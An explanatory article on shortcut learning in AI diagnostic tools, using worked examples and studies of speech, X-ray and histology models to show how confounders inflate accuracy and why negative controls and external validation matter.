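# Shortcut learning and failed validation in AI diagnostic biomarkers

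## What a diagnostic model claims to measure

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only the silent parts of recordings of people describing a picture. The model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy. When they removed steady background noise, evened out the volume and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 63.1%.

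Many AI systems now take a voice recording, scan, tissue slide or sensor trace and return a score for a disease. Developers often present the score as a new biomarker that is quicker or cheaper than the existing test. They usually report high accuracy, but the Alzheimer's case shows that this accuracy may have little to do with the disease.

### Biomarkers and the claims made for them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a shared set of definitions called BEST. In BEST, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. A biomarker may be a molecule, a feature of tissue under the microscope or something visible on a scan. Doctors use a diagnostic biomarker to detect or confirm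 a disease, or to identify a subtype of it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) gives examples such as hemoglobin A1c in the blood for type 2 diabetes and chloride in sweat for cystic fibrosis.

With tests like these, people know what characteristic they are measuring. To build a learned model, developers supply recordings and diagnoses, and training finds whatever pattern in the recordings goes with the diagnoses. Researchers work out what the pattern was afterwards, if at all. The model's target is the disease or biological state that the developers want to detect. A model can score well even if the pattern it found is not a sign of the target.

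Researchers can make three different claims about a diagnostic score, but published results often support only the weakest, which is that the score separates two groups of people in a particular dataset. The silence model easily met that standard.

A stronger claim is that the score reflects the disease, for which the glossary distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Analytical validation establishes that a test performs acceptably as a measuring instrument under a specified protocol, which may cover how staff collect, handle and store samples. Qualified sites running the same test should get closely matching results. Clinical validation establishes that the test acceptably identifies or predicts what it is supposed to. A model that depends on the microphone may fail analytical validation, since a second clinic with different equipment could get different scores from the same patients.

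The strongest claim is that using the score helps patients. The glossary calls this clinical utility and defines it as a net improvement in health, or useful information about diagnosis, treatment, management or prevention. A model can detect a disease accurately and still have little utility, for instance if it flags only patients whom any doctor would have recognized.

### How developers train and test a classifier

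A classifier is a model that assigns cases to categories, here "disease" and "no disease". Developers collect examples and label each one, normally with a reference diagnosis that doctors reached by other means. They then split the examples, usually at random, into a training set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores agree with the training labels. The developers then run the finished model on the test set and compare its scores with the test labels, which were not used in training.

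Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The invented scores below, for ten people, show how the two trade off.

| Group | Scores | Positive at a threshold of 0.5 | Positive at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people with the disease | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 | 4 of 5 (sensitivity 80%) | 5 of 5 (sensitivity 100%) |
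| Five people without it | 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 1 of 5 (specificity 80%) | 2 of 5 (specificity 60%) |

Lowering the threshold catches the last patient but adds another false alarm. The choice of threshold depends partly on which error does more harm, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random person with the disease gets a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. In the table, there are 25 possible pairs of one person with the disease and one without. The person with the disease has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

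How much a doctor can trust a positive result also depends on how common the disease is. At the threshold of 0.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. In a study where half the participants are ill, 80% of the positive results are correct. In a screening program for 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, the same test produces 80 true positives and 1,980 false positives, so about 4% of the positive results are correct. This is why the FDA-NIH group insists on describing a test's performance for the population in which doctors will use it.

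All these measures compare scores with labels. They don't show what in the recording produced the score, so the source of the test data matters a lot. Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as the training data, while external validation uses data from other places, periods or populations, such as another site (a hospital, clinic or laboratory). External validation is still uncommon in some busy areas of research. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%) of 705 studies published up to August 2026.

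Leakage can inflate a model's score even on an internal test. It occurs when the test contains information that the model could not have in real use, most often because one person contributed several recordings. If some of them are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by recognizing the voice and reproducing the diagnosis that went with it. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping one randomly chosen recording per participant. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) extended the silence test to five other collections of clinical speech in *All I Hear is Noise*, and they kept all of a speaker's recordings on one side of the split. Patient ID numbers can also cause leakage. Liu and colleagues describe a breast cancer contest in which the organizers had left these numbers in the data, where they correlated strongly with malignancy.

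### Shortcuts, confounders and a horse

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard general description of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position was no longer linked to shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position and not shape, the feature its makers intended.

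At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Some of those fail on new data of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. The rest pass, and they include both the intended solution and the shortcuts. Only a test on systematically different data can distinguish these, because shortcuts fail on it and the intended solution does not. A random split into training and test sets cannot distinguish them because it makes the two sets alike by design.

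Medical researchers have since shifted the emphasis from failure on new data to causation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) defines a shortcut as something a model exploits that predicts the label in the training data but is not causally related to the task. The two definitions usually identify the same models. Under a working definition that fits both, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the intended sign of the target.

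A confounder is different from a shortcut, although the two words are often used as synonyms. A confounder is a variable associated with both the input and the diagnosis, so it can make the two appear linked. Suppose one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, and its staff place a metal token on each chest X-ray. The hospital is the confounder, and the token is the shortcut, because it is the feature of the image that a model can detect.

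Shortcut use is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner but only 2 of 35 when he could not, and he needed a questioner who knew the answer. He was reacting to small changes in posture that people made unknowingly as his taps neared the right number. Pfungst learned more by removing this cue than the commission could have learned by watching Hans give more correct answers.

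### Where shortcuts come from

An acquisition shortcut comes from how a recording was made or processed, such as the device, room, settings or file format. One of the collections that Jouaiti and Ma examined contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. They instead tested a classifier on the silences, and it identified where recordings had been made with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect). Information about the room is harmless by itself, but it becomes a shortcut when patients and healthy volunteers tend to be recorded in different rooms.

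Other shortcuts come from characteristics of the patient. Müller and Berens studied the detection of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. If most of the training patients with effusion are men, then anything on the image that indicates a man also predicts effusion. The extreme case is identity confounding, where a model identifies individuals and reproduces their diagnoses from the training data instead of detecting disease. This can happen when recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data.

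The process of care and the recruitment of patients also leave traces in the data. In a widely used public set of brain tumor scans, radiologists chose which slices of each scan to include, so the data reflect some of their judgment. Several collections of X-rays for detecting COVID-19 took their positive and negative images from separate sources. Such collections fit two categories, because recruitment ties the diagnosis to the source, but the visible cue may well be a difference between scanners.

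Hardly anyone would defend these shortcuts, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from background hiss. A model is harder to judge when it responds to real biology other than the condition it is named for.

### Biology that accompanies the target

Developers now train models to infer a tumor's mutations from the stained tissue slides that pathologists have long used to judge tumors. One target is BRAF, a gene whose mutations affect the choice of treatment. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA caused by defective DNA repair. A model trained on BRAF labels can therefore do well by recognizing the typical appearance of MSI tumors.

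*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, March 2026) found such dependencies throughout the field's datasets, in an analysis of more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy fell substantially among patients who shared the same status on an accompanying feature, such as MSI. For some tasks, the models also added little to what a pathologist already knows. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that they reached just over 80%, while tumor grade alone, a routine rating of how abnormal the cells look, gave about 75%. Co-author Kim Branson, of the drug company GSK, compared the BRAF models to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

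Not everyone regards a model's dependence on correlated biomarkers as a defect. TU Dresden (2025) described a colorectal cancer model that recognizes visual patterns shared by several mutations rather than identifying each alteration independently. It matched and in part exceeded established single-target models in predicting BRAF mutations, MSI and other markers. On this view, several mutations change the tissue together, and a model that detects their joint effect has found something real. The Dresden group and Dawood and colleagues largely agree about what such models respond to. But Dawood and colleagues argue that overall results conceal this dependence, so a multi-target model's good overall result does not answer their objection. After a reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to their methods, they added models that predict several biomarkers at once, and performance again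 dropped within subgroups.

The definitions do not settle the matter either. Under BEST, a biomarker must indicate a process, and a correlated sign may do that. A cue that accompanied BRAF mutations in every population would never fail on new data, so it would not count as a shortcut under the description by Geirhos and colleagues. A strictly causal definition might still exclude it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

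Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) discusses how confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation could affect treatment. High MSI predicts a response to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumor, such as pembrolizumab. The common BRAF mutation calls for a different drug combination, which targets the gene's signaling pathway. A model that cannot tell the two apart may have a high AUROC and still lead a doctor to the wrong drug. One reviewer doubted that oncologists would accept a prediction at 90% accuracy when a direct laboratory test is available. Dawood and colleagues agreed that the models should not replace molecular testing. They proposed using them for triage, where a positive result leads to a molecular test, and for research on stored tissue that can no longer be tested that way.

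Triage seems a reasonable use, but a confirmatory test can only correct false positives. It doesn't help a patient with a BRAF mutation and no MSI whose score was too low for anyone to order the test. The number of such patients depends on how strongly the two features are associated, which varies between populations. Dawood and colleagues note that changes in these associations alone can raise or lower a model's AUROC at another hospital, so a good external result is weaker evidence for this kind of model than it appears.

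## Why a model can score well without detecting the disease

Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how far its scores are from the labels. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model bases a correct score on a shadow on the lung or on a hospital's metal token in the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes such a model as an estimate of P(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given the image X. Anything in the image that changes this probability can help lower the loss, including things no doctor would look at.

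### Easy cues and faint signs

When an image contains both a sign of the disease and a shortcut, a model does not always rely on the more accurate of the two. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2020, in a simple experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). They built images from two halves, pairing a handwritten 0 with a car in one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck in the other, so either half was enough for a perfect score. The networks used only the digit, and their predictions stayed the same when the researchers swapped the vehicle. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. The 2026 work adds that networks do attend to the vehicles if their top-ranked components are taken as the most important features, so they may not ignore the vehicles as completely as the experiment suggested.

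Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated data in which the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time. When a shortcut matched the label only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models. In a version with pictures, a standard image network relied on the larger of two colored shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. If medical images behave the same way, models would tend to rely on scanner noise over signs of early disease, because the noise covers the whole image and a small tumor covers very little of it.

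*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network can learn a shortcut instead of the true rule. The correct label depends on whether two yes/no inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of cases. The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially fast, and the network soon classifies most cases correctly and with confidence. Those cases then contribute very little to further adjustments, so the network stalls in learning the true rule, even with enough data to learn it if there were no shortcut. Accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut is right and 0% on cases where it is wrong.

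The proof applies only when the exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay at a fixed share of the data, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the true rule too.

More data might therefore seem to be the cure, but Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to doubt it. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Take three invented rules:

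| Rule | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the background of the image | 100 | 0.5 | below 3,000 |
| Use the signs of disease | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 to 90,000 |
| Use the signs of disease, plus faint traces of the hospital | 10,000 | 0.1 | above 90,000 |

In theory, a network learns a simple shortcut instead of signs of the disease when data are scarce, and can learn a complicated shortcut when data are plentiful. Marty and colleagues tested this theory on images of handwritten digits with an easy shortcut (color) and a difficult one (a large set of watermarks), and the networks relied on the features the theory predicted. Real hospital data don't show what intermediate amount of data, if any, would avoid both kinds of shortcut.

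### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose researchers pool 1,000 patients who have a disease with 1,000 who do not. Hospital A is a referral center, so it supplies most of the ill patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Without the disease | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The hospitals use different makes of scanner, and a model has learned to tell them apart. It gives every patient from hospital A a score of 1 and every patient from hospital B a score of 0. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, even though it detects nothing about the disease, because 800 of the 1,000 ill patients are from hospital A and 800 of the 1,000 others are from hospital B.

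Calculating the AUROC means pairing each ill patient with each patient who is not ill, which makes a million pairs. In 640,000 of them (800 × 800), the ill patient comes from A and the other from B, so the model orders them correctly. In 40,000 (200 × 200), it orders them wrongly. In the remaining 320,000, both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUROC is (640,000 + 160,000) / 1,000,000, or 0.8.

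At hospital A alone, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Accuracy would hide this failure, because the model calls everyone at hospital A ill and is right about the 800 who are, for an accuracy of 80%.

The same calculation gives a general rule for any cue that is either present or absent. If a share *p* of the ill patients and a share *q* of the others have the cue, the AUROC is 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2. The result depends on how the researchers assembled the test set and not at all on the disease. Suppose they next validate the model at new hospitals that use the same two makes of scanner:

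| Test set | Ill patients on A's make of scanner | Other patients on that make | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from A and B | 80% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Hospital A alone | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| New hospitals, pooled in the same lopsided way | 80% | 20% | 0.8 |
| New hospitals, disease equally common at each | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| New hospitals, imbalance reversed | 20% | 80% | 0.2 |

In the third row, a useless model passes external validation with no loss of performance. The patients and hospitals are all new, but the confounding is the same. This is plausible because referral centers everywhere tend to have sicker patients and different equipment. A developer choosing between this model and one that detects the disease with an AUROC of 0.75 would pick the useless one, whether they went by the internal or the external result.

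Few real models would rely on the scanner alone. Suppose the X-rays also show a lung sign in 80% of ill patients and 20% of the others at both hospitals. A model that uses only this sign has an AUROC of 0.8. A model that combines the sign with the scanner reaches about 0.90 on the pooled data, but only 0.8 within either hospital. Learning the scanner therefore raises the pooled score even when the model already detects the disease, and the published figure would combine the two effects.

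Something similar happened with pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the model identified hospital systems almost perfectly and combined this with each system's pneumonia rate to predict the disease. It did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

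Early work on COVID-19 used even more lopsided data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset that several published models had used. Its 408 positive X-rays all came from a collection of journal figures and web images, and its negative X-rays all came from a single US hospital. Here *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so a model that only recognizes the source has a perfect AUROC. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's own models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

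Not all of the half that survived external testing came from detecting the disease, either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that both also contained differences in how patients were positioned. Any of these could support the external score if it correlated with the diagnosis in both datasets. They concluded that external testing alone may not expose a bad model. A large drop in score at a new hospital is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a stable score is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

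### How a cue comes to predict a diagnosis

The scanner predicts the disease because of how patients came to be in the dataset. Castro and colleagues recommend drawing this process as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two variables can be correlated in the data without either causing the other if another path in the graph connects them.

The first thing to establish about a dataset is whether the images influenced the labels. Melanoma changes how the skin looks, but if a laboratory diagnoses it from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the result. If a doctor labels the lesion by looking at the photograph, editing it could change the label. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce doctors' readings, including their mistakes. Because doctors order biopsies only for lesions that look suspicious, a dataset with biopsy labels doesn't represent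 skin lesions in general.

The scanner and the disease can be associated because they share a common cause, the site (scanner ← site → disease). For example, hospital A may serve an older population, and so see more of the disease, and also happen to use a particular make of scanner. Comparing patients within one site removes this association, which is why the AUROC fell to 0.5 at hospital A.

A **selection effect** can arise when symptoms and diagnosis both affect who is recruited. Suppose coughing is unrelated to a certain infection in a group of 4,000 people, with 1,000 in each combination of cough or no cough, infected or not. Researchers recruit infected volunteers at testing centers, where people go because they have symptoms, and uninfected volunteers through a general invitation. They enroll 80% of the infected people who cough and 20% of the infected people who don't. Among the uninfected,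 they enroll 20% of those who cough and 80% of those who don't.

The study now contains 800 infected people who cough and 200 who don't, along with 200 uninfected people who cough and 800 who don't. These are the same numbers as in the two-hospital table. A cough detector would detect the infection with an AUROC of 0.8 in this study and 0.5 in the population. Recruitment linked to both symptoms and test results was a central problem for a large UK study of COVID-19 in audio recordings.

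Castro and colleagues point out that selection does less harm when it depends on only the image or only the diagnosis. If researchers select by image alone, for instance by discarding blurred scans, the probability of a diagnosis given the image, P(Y | X), does not change. If they select by diagnosis alone, they change how common the disease is in the dataset, which they can correct for if they know the true rate. Selecting on both creates a spurious association between image and diagnosis, which researchers generally cannot remove without knowing how the selection worked.

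Treatment can be a **mediator** between the disease and the image (disease → treatment → image), so the disease causes the cue through medical care. *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* (Banerjee et al., 2023) gives the examples of chest tubes and the markers on portable X-rays from intensive care. A tube indicates that a doctor has already found and treated something. Comparing patients within one hospital would not reveal this shortcut, because treated patients have tubes at every hospital. The model would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

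A hospital can be a mediator too. In *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) imagine four hospitals that each stamp their own watermark on X-rays. COVID-19 affects which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature whose route to the diagnosis changes between the training setting and the places where people will use the model. The watermark is therefore a shortcut at a fifth hospital, but it need not be one if only the original four use the model and their admissions stay the same. That seems too lenient for a diagnostic tool, since the watermark only identifies the hospital, which the doctors there already know.

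### Equal scores from different cues

In the two-hospital study, a model that uses only the lung sign and a model that uses only the scanner have the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC on held-out patients, so the test cannot distinguish them. At a single new hospital, the lung-sign model would keep its AUROC of 0.8, while the scanner model's would drop to 0.5.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The paper distinguishes this from a structural failure, where the shortcut improves the held-out score, so any good training run should pick it up. The model that combines the lung sign with the scanner is a structural failure. So is one of the paper's own examples, a skin cancer model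 that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. When a procedure is underspecified, a good model may exist and training may still return a different one, for reasons as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tried them on a type of camera not in the training data. The ten AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference was larger than sample size would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on all four familiar camera types, but markedly different calibration on the fifth. Ten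 versions of a skin disease model also varied in accuracy on one group of skin tones, although D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory (p = 0.03).

Simple models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. The models all did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but a model's performance on that group was only weakly correlated with its performance on participants from other backgrounds (the rank correlation was 0.135).

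An external result therefore applies only to the particular model that researchers tested. If a company retrains the model with the same code and data, the new version may behave differently on an unfamiliar scanner even if its internal score is unchanged. Studies rarely report enough to reveal such differences. In Phuntsho and colleagues' review of adapted medical imaging models, only 10 of 705 studies reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

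### Limits of the theory

These arguments prove only that a model can score well through a shortcut, not that any particular model does. Site can be a shortcut only if it predicts the diagnosis in the training data and can be inferred from the input. Müller and Berens found that the models' reliance on shortcuts depended on how strong the confounding was in training.

When patients in one group are mislabeled more often, a model can copy that bias only if it can recognize the group, and how well it can do so varies between datasets. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to predict patients' sex, age group or race from medical images. For sex, the AUROC was about 0.98 on two sets of chest X-rays but only 0.64 on one set of retinal photographs. They then mislabeled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained disease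 models on the altered labels. The mislabeling did no statistically significant damage in any dataset where the AUROC for recognizing the group was below 0.9.

A model may recognize a cue without using it for diagnosis. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) makes this point about information that researchers can decode from a model's internal representation. Shortcut learning requires such information to be present, but its presence does not prove that shortcut learning has occurred.

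The theory is also a poor guide to the remedy, because forbidding any dependence on site can make a model less accurate. Researchers have developed several methods for removing site information from a model. A perfect detector in the two-hospital study would flag 80% of the patients at hospital A and 20% of those at hospital B, because that is how many are ill, so its results would depend heavily on site. If it had to flag the same share at both hospitals, say half, it would miss 300 ill patients at A and raise 300 false alarms at B. Its accuracy would drop from 100% to 70%, and no other share would do better.

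Jones and Glocker prove more generally that when the test data resemble the training data, a method cannot remove group information that the model was using without also losing information about the disease. Removing it can help only if the link between group and disease is spurious and will disappear where doctors use the model. In the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, source and diagnosis coincided completely, so removing all information about the source from a model would also have removed all information about the diagnosis.

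Correcting for how common the disease is at each hospital is not always enough, because the ill patients may also differ between hospitals. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, inconsistent referral policies mean that patients in different places have their ultrasound scans at different stages of disease. Suppose patients with pleural effusion are scanned late at hospital A, when there is a lot of fluid, and early at hospital B. The amount of fluid then predicts the hospital, so a method that removes whatever predicts the hospital will also remove some of the information about fluid that the model should use. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that some differences between groups of patients are biological, and that a model may then be right to use them.

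Researchers cannot tell from the data which case applies. Different causes produced identical tables in the cough study and the two-hospital study, and Jones and Glocker note that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) leaves the decision to an expert who can examine why the groups differ, for example whether one sex tends to be diagnosed later than the other.

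## Tests that remove the disease from the input

Pfungst showed that Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioner by hiding the questioner. Researchers who suspect that a diagnostic model relies on a shortcut often don't know which cue to hide, so they remove the part of the input that could show the disease. For example, they delete the speech from a voice recording or black out the lungs on a chest X-ray, then check whether the model is still accurate. This is a negative control, because a model that really detects the disease should now do no better than guessing. Another version keeps the input intact and trains the model to predict something the input should not reveal, such as what a patient drinks.

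Researchers can run the deletion test in two ways. The first is to train a new model on the stripped inputs. If it scores well, the dataset contains a cue to the diagnosis outside the deleted part, though earlier models may not have used it. The second is to test a model trained on complete inputs on stripped ones, which gives evidence about that particular model. But the model wasn't trained on X-rays with a black rectangle in the middle, and it may fail for that reason alone.

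### Silence in place of speech

Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by damage to the nervous system. Many researchers had tested dysarthria detectors on UA-Speech and TORGO, two public collections of recordings meant for speech recognition research. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) separated the recordings into speech and non-speech and trained seven kinds of classifier on each part. On UA-Speech, all seven were more accurate on the non-speech than on the speech, and six of them classified 84.5% to 100% of the speakers correctly from the non-speech. On TORGO, one method classified every speaker correctly from the non-speech but only 71.1% from the speech.

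Schu and colleagues estimated that the patients' recordings in UA-Speech were noisier, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of −7.6 decibels, compared with 3.7 decibels for the healthy speakers. The disease itself could account for some of that gap, because a weak voice also lowers the ratio. But it does not easily explain why classifiers did so well on the audio between the words.

Liu and colleagues repeated their silence test for Alzheimer's disease on recordings from several sources, and comparing the results is more informative than the well-known 98.9% figure alone.

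| Recordings | Accuracy on full recordings | Accuracy on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, cleaned | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin speakers from a Shanghai hospital | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. Conference organizers selected and cleaned parts of it to make the ADReSS and ADReSSo competition datasets. Full recordings gave about 80% in every dataset except the original Pitt files, where the result was about 15 points higher. The difference probably came from the background of the recordings.

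The 63.1% accuracy that remained after cleaning may not reflect any ability to detect Alzheimer's. Liu and colleagues used data from 168 people with Alzheimer's and 99 without, so a model that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time.

They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labeling each interviewer with the diagnosis of the person they were interviewing. Accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings. The room and equipment, which both speakers shared, are a likelier explanation than interviewers speaking differently to someone who is struggling, because the model had learned only from participants' voices.

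A shortcut is harder to rule out in ADReSSo. Its two groups are nearly equal in size, so 61.3% on silence is somewhat better than guessing. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) tested different models on the same collection, repeating each experiment with 50 random seeds, and found a mean AUROC of up to 0.66 on the non-speech parts. The organizers' cleaning of the audio did not consistently lower this score. The file format may be one cause, because one audio encoding occurred only among the healthy participants. But the encoding left its clearest trace between 14 and 16 kHz, and the models received audio only up to 8 kHz, so the link to their scores is plausible but indirect.

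The AUROC on non-speech was even higher, at 0.75, in a set of Spanish recordings from Chile. Staff had recorded 16 of the 21 patients but only 2 of the 18 healthy participants at a low sampling rate. Ten healthy participants' files were in a compressed format that no patient's file used. Converting all the recordings to the lowest sampling rate did not remove the difference, perhaps because the devices differed in other ways. The same researchers had earlier published a detector with excellent results on ADReSSo, and now think recording conditions partly explain those results.

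### Five more speech collections

In their September 2026 study of five more collections, Jouaiti and Ma compared the full audio with the silent parts and with only the first second, each before and after noise removal. They used three feature sets: 6,373 standard acoustic measurements, a compact set of 88, and the internal representation of wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech model. The table gives the F1 scores in that order.

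| Collection and target | People | Full audio | Silence | Full audio, denoised | Silence, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.72, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 275 | 0.66, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.74 | 0.61, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.60, 0.69 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.87, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.59, 0.46 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.60, 0.54 |
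| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72, 0.69, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.48, 0.62 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 128 | 0.76, 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.66, 0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that across all datasets, silence "frequently matched or exceeded full-audio performance". The table only partly supports this. Silence matched or outperformed full audio in 11 of 30 comparisons, and three of those 11 are from UCLASS, where the target was the recording location. Silence never outperformed full audio on Neurovoz and did so in only one of six comparisons on MDVR-KCL.

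Four of the 11 are for depression, but the scores there are close to what a model would get by always answering "not depressed". Of the 275 people in the collection, 209 are not depressed, so such a model would be right about 76% of the time and miss none of the 209. Its F1 would be 0.86 on the people who are not depressed and 0 on those who are. The study weights each group's F1 by its size, which would give this model a score of about 0.66 (0.76 × 0.86). Eight of the 18 scores that Jouaiti and Ma report for this collection, including those for the first second, are no higher than that, and the best is 0.75. Silence could easily match full audio because the full-audio models had hardly learned to detect depression.

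On TORGO, the silence scores are high and fall after denoising, as expected if background noise were the cue. Silence still scored 0.92 after Jouaiti and Ma equalized the loudness, so volume alone doesn't explain the scores. But they tested on about a fifth of the 15 speakers, and we can learn little from about three people about other speakers, however many recordings they make. An earlier result from Schu and colleagues agrees with theirs and is stronger evidence, because it comes from testing on every TORGO speaker in turn.

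The results for MDVR-KCL were mostly what we would expect from a sound dataset. On the original audio, full recordings scored 0.74 to 0.87, while silence alone scored 0.46 to 0.59. The one exception was a score of 0.87 from denoised silence, which appeared with only one of the three feature sets. The test set had about seven people, so this result may well be due to chance.

On Neurovoz, using only the silent parts of the recordings gave scores within 0.01 of those for the full audio with two of the three feature sets. The dataset's creators say they recorded everyone in the same conditions on the same equipment. The test set had about 22 people, and the two groups are nearly equal in size, so always giving the same answer would score only about 0.35. Denoising barely changed the full-audio scores but cut the silence scores to between 0.48 and 0.62. Something in the silent parts seems to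 be associated with Parkinson's disease, and it may or may not be a shortcut.

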